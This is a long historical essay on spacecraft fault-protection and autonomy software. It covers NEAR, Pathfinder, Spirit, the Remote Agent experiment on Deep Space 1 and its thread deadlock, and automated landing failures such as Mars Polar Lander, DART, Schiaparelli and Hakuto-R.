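The team found the cause of the abort within two days and ran a new 24-minute burn on 3 January 1999. By then the spacecraft was almost a million km from Eros, according to Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar in *NEAR Mission Design*. It entered orbit on 14 February 2000, 13 months late and with almost no spare fuel. Hoffman and colleagues, who formed the review board, thought that if the list had been complete, NEAR could probably have used one of its backup burns and kept to schedule.

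The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 software errors, but could not explain why the trouble lasted so long. The command list for the 1997 burn had included the missing command, and nobody knew when or why it had disappeared. Before the burn, operators had simulated a success but not an abort. Every abort simulated afterwards showed the damage. The board concluded that an error in a settings table can be as dangerous as an error in code, so the tables need the same testing. It also found that the safe modes were too complicated and required too many handovers between computers.

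The board found no sign that any of the protection rules had malfunctioned, but together the rules had allowed the kind of fuel loss they were meant to prevent.

### Many simple rules

By Cancro's count, the number of rules on APL's spacecraft grew from 64 on ACE to 165 on NEAR and 259 on CONTOUR, a comet probe that NASA launched in 2002. Designers let rules switch other rules on and off, so that one rule could detect a fault and others could choose a response to suit the spacecraft's current state. They also began to use rules for routine work unrelated to faults.

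MESSENGER, which left for Mercury in 2004, had only 208 rules, but they used an average of 10.2 values each, against 2.4 on CONTOUR. Cancro multiplies the number of rules by the average number of values per rule and estimates that MESSENGER's system was about three and a half times as complex as CONTOUR's. This crude measure ignores how the rules affect one another, so the estimate is probably too low. An engineer can check a single rule by reading it, but to check 200, the team has to know which of them can be active together and in what order they will fire.

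Testing took longer as a result. For STEREO, a pair of solar observatories, testers needed a year to check 66 requirements, at about 14 staff hours each. APL also tried a model checker, a program that searches a model of the rules for any case that breaks a requirement. It checked up to one requirement a second. Cancro warns that the method fails on very large models and cannot replace tests on real hardware, because the model may leave out whatever goes wrong in flight. NASA tried another approach on Deep Space 1 in 1999, giving the software a model of the spacecraft to work out which part had failed.

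Before launch, APL tested how NEAR would respond to burn aborts and excessive thruster use, but it used earlier versions of the attitude software. The software had changed by the time a burn aborted in flight, so the test results no longer reliably showed how the fault-protection rules would behave.

### Computers that kept restarting

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and a few days later its computer began resetting itself. Jones (1997) circulated an account of the problem, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, and Glenn Reeves, who had led the software team, then wrote his own.

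Pathfinder's computer, like the Apollo lunar module's, gave each task a priority. A high-priority task distributed new data from the spacecraft's devices eight times a second. A low-priority task handled the weather instruments. Both tasks used the same list, and a software lock let only one task use it at a time.

The trouble began when medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The data task had to wait for the lock, which the weather task could not release until the medium-priority tasks had finished. Programmers call this priority inversion, because the medium-priority tasks delayed a higher-priority one.

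Many computers have a watchdog, a check that forces a reset when software misses a deadline. On Pathfinder, the task that set up each new round of data traffic served as the watchdog, resetting the computer if the data task had not finished the previous round. Jones says every reset lost data, but Reeves says data already collected survived, though the rest of that day's activities had to wait until the next day.

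JPL's engineers repeated the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours, helped by a tracing tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. The fix was priority inheritance, in which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for it. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had published the method in 1990 (Jones and Reeves 1997). Pathfinder's commercial operating system offered it as a setting, but the supplier, Wind River, had left it off to save time. Changing the setting would affect many other locks, so the team tested the change thoroughly before sending it to Mars.

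The engineers had seen the fault before landing, failed to reproduce it, and given it a lower priority than the landing software. Reeves defends that choice because they knew a reset would not endanger the spacecraft. They had also tested only up to the highest data rates they thought likely, and the link from Mars supported higher ones. Reeves concludes that engineers who fly commercial software should know how it works.

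A reset cleared Pathfinder's problem for a while, but when the Mars rover Spirit developed a different fault in January 2004, each reset brought it back. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly* (Reeves and Neilson) traces the fault to the rover's file system. When Spirit deleted a file, it freed space in its flash storage, which keeps data without power, but not the working memory that held the file's directory entry. On 21 January, the rover's 18th sol, the working memory ran out. The operating system suspended the task that had tried to allocate more, a health monitor detected this, and the computer reset. As it restarted, it read the same directories from flash and filled its memory again.

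The designers had allowed for repeated resets and built in waits to give people time to intervene. The software waited 15 minutes before each of the first two resets and an hour before the third, then repeated the pattern. Controllers received their first clear evidence of the resets on sol 20, during one of the hour-long waits.

But the suspended task also held a lock that the rover needed in order to shut down, so Spirit stayed on at night and drained its batteries. The software responded to low power by trying to shut down, which failed for the same reason. A separate hardware circuit then disconnected the batteries, and the rover stayed off until sunlight reached its panels.

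That morning, controllers repeatedly sent a command to start the computer without its flash storage. The team called this "crippled mode", an idea from Pathfinder. The hardware could process the command without the software. By early afternoon they could shut Spirit down, less than a day before its twin, Opportunity, was due to land. Over the next 11 sols they diagnosed the fault, deleted old files, and erased and rebuilt the storage. Science resumed on sol 33.

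NASA's *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly (2004)* attributes the anomaly to incorrect settings in operating system software. Reeves and Neilson trace the problem further back to a rushed development schedule. The team had meant to finalise those settings after observing the rover's memory use in tests, but never finished doing so. Nobody had looked at data from one rehearsal that showed free memory shrinking.

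In April 2004, JPL sent both rovers new software that cleared out the entries for deleted files. It also let a rover enter crippled mode by itself after repeated resets, a rescue that had previously needed people on Earth.

### Handing control back

Fault protection was in regular use decades before any spacecraft planned its own day. Managers may have accepted it early because it usually ends with people back in control. This explanation fits well with the designs of NEAR, which was supposed to wait for permission to leave safe mode, and Spirit, whose computer delayed its own resets to give controllers a chance to intervene. With such designs, a mission might lose some days of science to a false alarm in cruise, a loss that managers could estimate in advance.

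This evidence is indirect because it comes from what engineers built, not from what managers said. Amini and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that engineers first automated whatever had to happen faster than a signal could travel. That would also explain attitude control and landing, which spacecraft were already doing by the 1960s without returning control to the ground partway through. It also explains critical sequences, in which the software has to continue alone. Voyager 2's backup program was written for a spacecraft that people might never be able to command again.

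Speed therefore better explains why engineers delegated these decisions at all. The handover to ground controllers explains the form safe mode took, and perhaps why managers were comfortable leaving it on for years. But the handover guaranteed less than it seems to, because a spacecraft could lose fuel it needed before controllers regained control. Clementine had no fuel left for its next target, and NEAR lost 29 kg of fuel, leaving it with little or no margin.

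If the handover explanation is right, managers should have been slower to accept software that repairs a fault and then resumes the mission without approval. In 2010 Cancro described recovery to a working state as something for future spacecraft, and Amini and colleagues were still asking for it in 2020. Technical difficulty may account for some of that delay, because restoring a damaged spacecraft to working order is harder than pointing its solar panels at the Sun.

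## The Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1, 1995 to 2000

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent ran for about 35 hours on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched the previous October to test twelve new technologies. It planned the spacecraft's activities, repaired faults, and wrote a new plan when a repair failed, without approval from Earth. Engineers at JPL and at NASA's Ames Research Center in California had built the program and staged the faults it repaired. On the second day, an unplanned error in the program's own code stopped it.

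### Fewer people in the control room

Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, describe how deep-space missions worked at the time. Planners chose which observations to make, and other staff turned those choices into a command sequence, which they often tested on a simulator. Specialists in each part of the spacecraft then compared its telemetry with the predictions. This approach produced a great deal of science per hour but required many highly trained people.

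NASA set up the New Millennium programme in response to its shrinking budget, as a series of flights to test technology for later missions. Deep Space 1 was the first. Doug Bernard, who managed Remote Agent at JPL, said in JPL's announcement of the experiment that the software could allow missions that had recently seemed too costly or too dependent on controllers. With goal-based commanding, controllers would send the spacecraft goals and would no longer have to write the timed commands.

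The team built on the design of Cassini, which NASA was preparing to send to Saturn. If Cassini's main engine failed during its braking burn, the software would switch to the spare, restart the same command sequence and recalculate how much braking remained. But engineers had worked out this recovery procedure for one burn on one spacecraft. Pell and colleagues argue that a spacecraft could recover this way at other times only if it could write its own sequences.

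In 1995 the team spent about six months on a prototype and tested it in a simulation of Cassini's arrival at Saturn. The prototype replanned after many kinds of failure, including some caused by mistakes in the simulator, and still got the simulated spacecraft into orbit in time. NASA then made Remote Agent part of Deep Space 1's flight software.

Remote Agent kept that role only until March 1997, when the project overhauled the flight software and based it on Mars Pathfinder's instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the team's report on the project, gives no reason for the change. Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during the quiet cruise between planets. Its developers had to keep contact with the flight team to a minimum, and apart from agreeing on the interface between the two sets of software, they had little contact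 until three months before the experiment. The whole effort, including the prototype, cost $8 million.

The flight software could override Remote Agent. Every message to or from Remote Agent passed through a small program that could cut Remote Agent off on a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection. Remote Agent responded to faults at slightly lower thresholds than fault protection did, so it had the first chance to fix a problem. If it took too long, fault protection would shut it down and take over.

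### One goal through three programs

Remote Agent had three parts that worked together, and it flew with two standing goals. It was to spend an hour each day working out the spacecraft's position, and to run the ion engine, which pushes gently for long periods, for no more than twelve hours.

The planner received the goal and the spacecraft's current state. Under the rules in its model, finding the spacecraft's position required pictures of asteroids, so the planner requested a list of suitable ones from AutoNav, Deep Space 1's separate navigation software. The camera also had to point at an asteroid while taking its picture, so the planner added a turn. Another rule prevented it from scheduling the pictures during thrusting.

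The planner chose the order of the steps, following rules that engineers had written. The rule for thrusting, for example, required 2,416 watts of power, a steady direction throughout, and an engine on standby immediately before and after. The planner placed activities on parallel timelines for things such as the camera, the engine and the spacecraft's direction, and adjusted them until every rule held. When it reached a dead end, it returned to an earlier choice and tried another, which programmers call backtracking. On a 20 MHz processor that it shared with the flight software, it needed 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan of 15 to 25 activities.

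The finished plan went to the executive, the part that carried it out. An entry such as "take navigation images" was too general for the camera, so the executive broke it down into individual commands and sent them one at a time. It also locked the conditions each activity depended on. If the camera had to stay on and something switched it off, the executive interrupted the activity and tried to turn the camera back on. The plan gave a range of permitted times for each step, which left time for small repairs.

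Livingstone, the third part, worked out the condition of the hardware. It received a copy of every command, predicted from its model what the sensors should read next, and compared this with the actual readings. If the executive turned on the camera but the switch sensor still read "off", either the switch or the sensor could be at fault. If a separate sensor showed the expected increase in current, the camera was probably on and the switch sensor was wrong. If the current had not changed, the switch had probably failed to close, and the simplest remedy was to repeat the command.

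Livingstone assigned every component a mode, such as "on", "off" or "stuck on", and searched for the most probable set of modes that did not contradict the readings. There were too many combinations to check them all. The model had twelve switches with seven possible modes each and twelve switch sensors with four each, and these alone gave 28 to the power of 12, or more than 200 million billion, combinations. When a combination contradicted the readings, Livingstone identified the part of it responsible and skipped every other combination that contained that part. It used the same model and method to find the least demanding set of commands that would restore what the executive needed.

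Unlike APL's fault rules, Livingstone could handle combinations of faults that nobody had listed, because it derived the response from how the parts were connected. Each component that could fail also had a mode called "unknown", which was consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could conclude that a part had failed in a way its designers had not foreseen. But it could reason only about parts in its model.

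If every repair failed, Livingstone reported that the camera was unusable. The executive then dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the broken camera. On most missions, a fault of this kind outside a critical sequence would have put the spacecraft into safe mode.

### Testing plans that nobody had written

Remote Agent would write its own command sequences during the flight, so its developers had to test it on many possible plans. They ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test computers, so they varied the goals, faults and timings of the plan they expected to fly and ran hundreds of these variations on cheaper machines with simpler simulators. Between April 1997 and April 1999 they filed 580 problem reports, 233 of them about the planner.

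The formal tests missed some of the planner's problems. The developers had assumed that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. Their test generator covered every pair of settings, but one failure depended on three: the time the engine took to start, the time until the next picture-taking session, and the length of a turn. In such cases the planner's rules were correct, but it backtracked until it ran out of time.

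In March 1999, the Deep Space 1 project added new restrictions. It wanted Remote Agent to leave the camera on, because switching it off might affect the camera's temperature, and to thrust for about twelve hours instead of four days, to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid in July. The developers replaced their six-day plan with a two-day one. They had already intended to simulate a camera switch that was stuck on, and they now kept the simulated fault in place for both days so that Remote Agent could not turn the camera off.

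The shorter schedule had less slack, which made planning harder. Remote Agent might have to replan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. The developers could not test them all, so they identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests around them. They found two more bugs and estimated that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times.

By then the team had become reluctant to change the code. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every correction. It rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Each correction could introduce a new error, and the team no longer had time to repeat the tests, so the board often preferred to keep a known bug and avoid the conditions that triggered it.

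### 17 to 21 May 1999

The experiment had three weeks reserved from 10 May, but on 6 May an unrelated problem put Deep Space 1 into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project took back the third week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. With one week left, managers agreed to go directly to the two-day test. This meant skipping a 12-hour trial with a plan made on Earth, which the team had designed to build the managers' confidence. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, takes this decision as strong evidence that the managers already trusted the software, but the lack of time explains it at least as well.

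At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, telemetry confirmed that Remote Agent was in control. The spacecraft was nearly 120 million km from Earth, so a signal took more than 13 minutes to make the round trip. As the planner worked on its first plan, it alarmed its developers by backtracking much more than it had in a rehearsal the day before under supposedly identical conditions. They later found that the spacecraft and the test computer had different lists of asteroids, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem from the one they had rehearsed. Bernard and colleagues admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

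Engineers next simulated the camera fault with false sensor readings that showed the switch as stuck on. After repeatedly failing to turn the camera off, Remote Agent wrote a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using. The spacecraft then turned to its asteroids, took pictures and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday 18 May, the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down on schedule. The plan had stopped, but the program was still running and the spacecraft was healthy. Remote Agent could also accept simple commands one at a time, like an ordinary sequencer, so the team used such commands to retrieve information about its state before halting the experiment that afternoon. By the team's estimate, the experiment had met 70% of its objectives. They identified the cause of the problem later that afternoon.

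JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) credits the software with supplying all the clues to its own failure, and quotes Nicola Muscettola of Ames as saying that it gave a list of possible reasons for the bug. Bernard and colleagues instead describe people diagnosing the failure by reading telemetry and ruling out explanations. Their account is more convincing because the Livingstone model they describe covered hardware such as switches, valves and sensors, and had no component for a stuck executive.

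By Wednesday 19 May, after about ten hours of overnight work, the team had designed and tested a six-hour plan for the remaining objectives, along with a patch for the bug. The project's managers accepted the plan but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough. They judged the bug very unlikely to recur within six hours, partly because it was so rare on the ground. That was a weak argument, since the ground tests had also given no hint of the failure in flight. However, the spacecraft had been safe throughout the first failure, and the team had prepared a procedure in case it happened again, so the decision risked little more than the rest of the experiment.

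The second run, on Friday 21 May, included three more simulated faults. When an electronics unit stopped responding, Remote Agent reset it. When a sensor gave a false reading, Livingstone correctly traced the problem to the sensor rather than the device it measured. When a thruster appeared to be stuck off, Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

A real fault also occurred when a message about the ion engine's state was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent as the engine was due to start. Nobody found out why. From then on, Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was wrong. Sending such messages repeatedly at regular intervals would have corrected the estimate, but the team had considered this unnecessary for a short experiment. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

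### How two threads waited for each other

The executive handled many tasks at once by dividing its work among threads, strands of a program that take turns on the processor. The computer could pause one thread between almost any two steps and run another. On 18 May, two threads that depended on signals from each other stopped permanently.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reproduces the faulty code with its names changed. Two threads each did some work, signalled the other, and then waited for a signal back. A signal woke a thread only if that thread was already waiting. To avoid missing an earlier signal, each thread recorded how many signals it had handled and compared this with a running count. The thread went to sleep if the numbers matched and handled the new signal if they differed.

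The deadlock needed these events in this order:

1. A compares the two numbers. They match, so A is about to go to sleep.
2. Before A does so, the computer pauses it and runs B.
3. B signals A. The count goes up, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nobody.
4. B checks for a signal from A, finds none and goes to sleep.
5. The computer resumes A at the point where it stopped. A has already made its comparison, so it does not look at the count again and goes to sleep.

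A and B were each asleep, waiting for the other to signal, so neither ran again. The command to shut down the engine came later in the plan they had been carrying out.

The remedy is to make the comparison and the decision to sleep a single step that the computer cannot interrupt, which programmers call a critical section. The executive's programmers had left one out here. An article in The New Stack, which Sharkey shared for discussion on a programmers' forum, reports that one of the coders had called a lower-level function of Lisp, the team's programming language, and bypassed the protections meant to prevent such errors.

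Muscettola said that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. On the spacecraft, it appeared within a day. The deadlock depended on exactly when the computer switched between threads, which varies with whatever else the computer is running, and the spacecraft ran a different mixture of work from the test computers. If the conditions had matched, 3,000 clean runs would have been good evidence that the bug occurred less than once in a thousand runs.

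### The same mistake, two years earlier

A model checker, the kind of program APL tried on its fault rules, can also find such errors, because it tries every order in which the threads could take turns. Havelund's group at Ames had used one, called SPIN, on part of the executive in April and May 1997. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing some 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model, and most of another week checking it. Each search took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states.

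They found five errors. One only wasted time, and the other four arose because threads ran in an order the programmers had not expected. The executive's developers agreed that testing would probably not have found them.

One of the four errors involved a thread that monitored locked conditions, such as the camera being on. The thread checked that the conditions held and that no new signal had arrived, then went to sleep. If a condition failed after the last check but before the thread slept, the thread missed the signal, and activities that depended on the condition continued. The group recommended a critical section around the check and the sleep. The error that stopped Remote Agent in 1999 had the same form, in another part of the executive.

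Nobody had used the model checker on that other part, which was written after the 1997 study ended. The study was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and Havelund's group had neither the assignment nor the staff to check the whole program. Even so, recommending a search for the same pattern in all new code would have taken very little effort.

After the failure, the group challenged itself to find the bug over a weekend, without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. They received the code on Friday 21 May. Some of them read through it, picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and passed these to colleagues without saying where they thought the error was. The colleagues built a small model in Java. On Sunday morning they ran it through a tool called Java PathFinder, which translated it for SPIN, and the search found the deadlock.

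The test was only partly blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. People therefore narrowed the search, and the model checker confirmed their suspicion. The experiment is good evidence that model checking can settle a question about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that it would have found the bug in the whole program, which was too large to check without drastic simplification.

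### "All objectives" and "political disaster"

On 7 June 1999, JPL announced that the experiment had met 100% of its objectives. This was accurate, but a program could meet all of them and still freeze on its second day. The broad aim had been to show that Remote Agent could run a spacecraft for an extended period. The formal list divided that aim into separate abilities, such as making a plan onboard, replanning after a failure and recognising a faulty part, and the team counted each ability as shown once it had worked in flight. NASA later named Remote Agent co-winner of its Software of the Year award, according to JPL's *Futuristic Software Demonstrated On Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* (1999).

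Ron Garret, then known as Erann Gat, had developed the language the team used to write the executive. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, the summary of a talk at Google, Garret (2012) calls the project "a resounding technological success, but a political disaster". He says the experiment was the only time up to then that an interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control, and that it was the reason NASA had flown no autonomous mission since.

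The later record supports Garret's statement for interplanetary missions but not for NASA as a whole. In 2000, Bernard and colleagues listed the projects that might use Remote Agent's technology next. They included two experimental space planes, the X-34 and X-37, a group of spacecraft called Deep Space 3 that would observe together, and equipment for making rocket propellant on a Mars lander in 2003. NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001, and Deep Space 3 never flew. The NASA spacecraft that left for Mars in 2003 were Spirit and Opportunity, whose operators wrote their daily plans on Earth. No onboard planner scheduled a Mars rover's day until October 2023, when Perseverance began using one, more than 24 years after Remote Agent's flight. In Earth orbit the gap was much shorter, because NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite had planning software from 2003.

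It is much harder to show that the experiment caused the gap. Managers had already removed Remote Agent from Deep Space 1's main software in March 1997, two years before anyone saw the deadlock. Within three days of the failure, they let it control the spacecraft again with a plan the team had written overnight, which suggests they had not lost faith in it. Garret's summary names no manager who rejected the technology and no project that dropped it because of the bug.

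Managers would also have had reasons for caution even if the flight had gone perfectly. Bernard and colleagues report that only one or two people on the team knew how to write the goals Remote Agent needed, a task they call a "black art". Even small changes to its models required laborious checks, and the planner was too slow for anything urgent. The flight had shown that Remote Agent could manage a quiet cruise, but people on Earth could also plan one. Few missions at the time needed autonomy, and Nesnas and colleagues observed that missions tend to adopt it when they cannot do without it.

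Other evidence fits Garret's view better. Bernard and colleagues concede that the planner made mission operators more uncomfortable than any other part of Remote Agent. When the software froze, the engine stayed on, which cannot have reassured them, even though the planner did not cause the freeze. The experiment was also meant to reduce the perceived risk of such software, and Nayak and colleagues believed it had made NASA's mission teams more willing to use it. But they wrote this within weeks of the flight, as members of the team, and the missions that followed did not support their claim.

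Garret is a biased witness too. In *Lisping at JPL* (2002), he warns that his account is "highly biased", and in *Lisping at JPL Revisited* (2023), he describes the earlier essay as half memoir and half screed. In a passage from the 2002 essay reproduced on a retrocomputing forum, he says that the team debugged and fixed the error during the flight. According to the project's report, however, the patch was never sent to the spacecraft. Garret saw the project from inside, so his account of how people at JPL reacted deserves some weight, but his explanation for a decade of decisions across NASA needs support from the people who made them.

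The experiment also gave Remote Agent less flight heritage than its results suggest. NASA JPL describes the bug as easy to correct for future uses, but future missions would not have flown the same code. By early 2000 the developers had rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++, and they expected to rewrite the executive in C by the end of that year. A manager considering Remote Agent after that would have been evaluating a new program that had never flown in space, although the ideas behind it had been demonstrated successfully.

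## Automatic landing and close approach, 1999 to 2026

Seven months after Remote Agent's flight, NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars. Managers could refuse to let software plan a quiet cruise, but they had to let it control a landing on Mars. Surveyor and Viking had already landed automatically, using radar. An automatic landing depends on an accurate estimate of the spacecraft's state. On four missions between 1999 and 2023, that estimate was wrong, and the software issued commands that did not suit the spacecraft's real situation.

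### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. Its team had to land on Mars for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, and had saved money by having the lander send no telemetry during the descent. With no flight data, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) relied on the design and on tests of similar hardware, and concluded that the engines had probably shut down 40 metres above the ground.

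Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two consecutive positive readings from any one sensor. But the legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, and the jolt could trigger a sensor for a few hundredths of a second. A false signal that lasted 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings, so the software recorded a touchdown and kept that record.

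About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software was due to start acting on the sensors. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The jolt had passed, so the sensor read "off" and passed the check. But the software had no instruction to clear the earlier record, so it shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at roughly 22, instead of the intended 2.4.

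The system requirements had forbidden any use of the sensor data before the final metres of the descent. Engineers omitted this restriction from the more detailed software requirements, so nobody tested for it. They did keep an instruction to start reading the sensors early, which contributed to the fault. The early readings were meant to keep the processor's workload steady, because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions.

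The team missed several chances to find the flaw. A leg test on 16 June 1997 produced the false signals, but the code reviewers did not consider them two weeks later, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent. In June 1998 technicians unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but they had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL specialists listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures, but they were satisfied after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described its software and testing.

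An engineer found the error by accident while testing a lander planned for 2001. He pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised when the engines later cut out. Engineers then unfolded that lander's legs twice in a chamber at Martian temperatures, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to stop the engines. This is strong evidence that the software would have failed if the lost lander was still working when it reached 40 metres. The board could not rule out six other plausible causes, including a loss of control and a landing site too rough to survive.

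JPL's board recommended testing software with brief false signals, repeating any test that had used faulty wiring, and having sensor engineers attend code reviews. It also wanted future landers to send telemetry during descent. The board thought omitting it had been a reasonable saving for one project, but not for a programme that needed to learn from each loss. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that NASA cancelled the 2001 lander while acting on a wider review of its Mars missions. Engineers later reused the hardware for Phoenix, which landed safely in 2008.

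### The DART rendezvous craft of 2005

NASA has given the name DART to two unrelated spacecraft. The first, Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, was meant to approach an old communications satellite called MUBLCOM in Earth orbit and manoeuvre around it on its own. It launched on 15 April 2005 and hit the satellite less than 11 hours later. NASA withheld the full investigation because of export rules but published a summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

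Navigation software usually predicts where a spacecraft should be and corrects the prediction with measurements, weighted by a setting called the gain. If DART's prediction and measurements differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the readings of its main GPS receiver. But the receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. Uncorrected, an error of that size would put the estimated position off by 108 metres after three minutes.

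Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch, so the software gave too much weight to its own prediction. A higher gain would have let new measurements correct the estimate. Instead, the prediction drifted until it triggered another reset, and this happened about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. The thrusters kept firing to correct path errors that existed only in the estimate, and DART used far more fuel than planned.

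The team already knew about the receiver's error but had never installed the correction. Most of them thought the software ignored the speed reading, so their simulator assumed the reading was perfect. The specification also wrongly listed the navigation software's error tolerance as 2 metres per second. The team had lowered the gain after correcting a units error in a simulation, but did not test the change properly because of pressure to launch on time.

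The faulty estimate then prevented DART from measuring its distance to the satellite. A laser sensor was tracking the satellite's direction and was supposed to start measuring distance too once DART passed through an imaginary sphere 200 metres behind the satellite. The sphere had a radius of only 6.3 metres, and DART missed it by less than two metres. The sensor therefore helped DART aim more and more accurately at the satellite but did not measure the distance to it.

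DART's collision-avoidance software used the same faulty estimate. It activated 83 seconds before the impact and had no useful effect. When the two spacecraft collided, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, but it estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second.

Ground staff had noticed the navigation trouble and high fuel use hours earlier, but they could not intervene because DART could not receive commands. Its designers considered this appropriate for a demonstration of autonomy, although it was not required by distance, since the signal delay in Earth orbit is a fraction of a second. A command to withdraw might have prevented the collision, but the staff did not know that the spacecraft would collide. MUBLCOM survived and returned to service, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for close approach.

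Scott Croomes, who chaired the board, told reporters that "there was not one single cause", SpaceNews reported. The board recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors. It also wanted engineers to check simulators as strictly as flight software, and to study what happens when a part gives poor data, since DART's team had considered only parts that failed completely. Some of DART's software came from the Pegasus rocket, where a fixed list of timed commands had worked well, and NASA's safety office warned that the agency should test such inherited code fully for each new use.

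### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. It sent telemetry to its mothership throughout the descent, so investigators could reconstruct its failure second by second. ESA published the findings of an outside inquiry in *ExoMars 2016* (2017), and West East Space reproduces the inquiry's timeline.

The parachute opened about three minutes after entry, and the lander began to swing beneath it. For a moment it rotated faster than its gyroscope unit could measure, and the unit set a flag to show this. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The team had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, but it stayed on for much longer. By the time it cleared, the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees,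 or nearly upside down.

The lander soon stopped swinging and descended normally, and its radar worked. The radar measured distance along its beam, so the software had to multiply this distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical to find the height. At 165 degrees the cosine is about −0.97, so a true reading of 4 km would give a height of almost 4 km below the ground. The inquiry's timeline describes the negative altitude as very large, which fits the geometry better than the several metres underground reported in BBC News' *Schiaparelli*.

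The software detected that the radar and the gyroscope unit disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because its designers had reasoned that the lander could not land without it. This reasoning was sound, and the radar readings were correct. But the software did not check whether the orientation was right, or whether a falling lander could be underground.

Because of the negative height, the software released the parachute and started the braking engines, shut the engines off after three seconds instead of the planned 30, and then switched on the equipment meant for use on the surface. Schiaparelli was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the ground at an estimated 540 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

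The inquiry blamed poor parachute modelling, the handling of the gyroscope's limit, weak fault protection, and poor management of subcontractors. The team had accepted the unit without a record of how long the flag lasted. The investigators thought the lander could still have survived the gyroscope error if the software had made other checks. Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that they urged more checks on the next ExoMars lander. Jan Woerner, then head of ESA, said that if the gyroscope had stayed within its range and the lander had survived, the agency would probably not have found the other weaknesses.

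### Hakuto-R Mission 1

Hakuto-R Mission 1, built by the Japanese company ispace, tried to land in the Moon's Atlas crater in April 2023. Its software rejected any altimeter reading that differed too much from its own estimate of the lander's height. The company had included this filter to keep the lander stable if a sensor failed.

As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured height rose by the same amount. The reading was correct, but it differed from the lander's estimate by more than the filter allowed, so the software treated the altimeter as faulty and ignored it from then on, as ispace (2023) explained. Relying on its estimate alone, the lander slowed to about 3 km/h, the speed intended for just above the surface, while it was still about 5 km up. It hovered until its fuel ran out, then fell and hit the ground at more than 320 km/h, according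 to figures in the Deccan Herald.

The company had changed the landing site several months before launch and admitted that it had not adequately considered the surrounding terrain, according to Space.com's *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater*. Simulating the new approach path over a detailed map would probably have revealed the problem, because the crater rim was already known.

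Accepting the altimeter's readings would have helped Hakuto-R, but Schiaparelli's software did accept its radar readings, and the lander crashed because the software combined a correct distance with a false orientation. A simple check for impossible values would have caught the negative height that resulted. Hakuto-R's height estimate always looked plausible, so its software needed either a map that included the rim or a second way to measure height. Mars Polar Lander's software, by contrast, recorded a false touchdown from a momentary signal that a correct program would have ignored.

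### Measuring speed from pictures

Cameras also helped spacecraft measure their own motion. The rover Spirit landed on Mars in January 2004 inside airbags, which could have torn if wind had carried it sideways too fast. Its radar measured height but not sideways speed, so engineers had added a downward-facing camera.

The camera took three pictures as the lander descended from roughly 2,000 to 1,400 metres. Software picked out distinctive patches of ground in one picture and searched for them in the next. It used the gyroscopes and radar to remove the movement between pictures caused by the lander's rotation and changing height, which left the sideways motion. The three pictures gave two measurements of speed, and the software compared the change between them with the acceleration recorded by other sensors. If these disagreed, it would discard the result.

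Spirit's measurements passed this check and showed that the lander was moving sideways too fast. Small rockets fired to tilt the structure above it, so that the main braking rockets also pushed against the drift. Opportunity used the same system three weeks later but did not need the correction.

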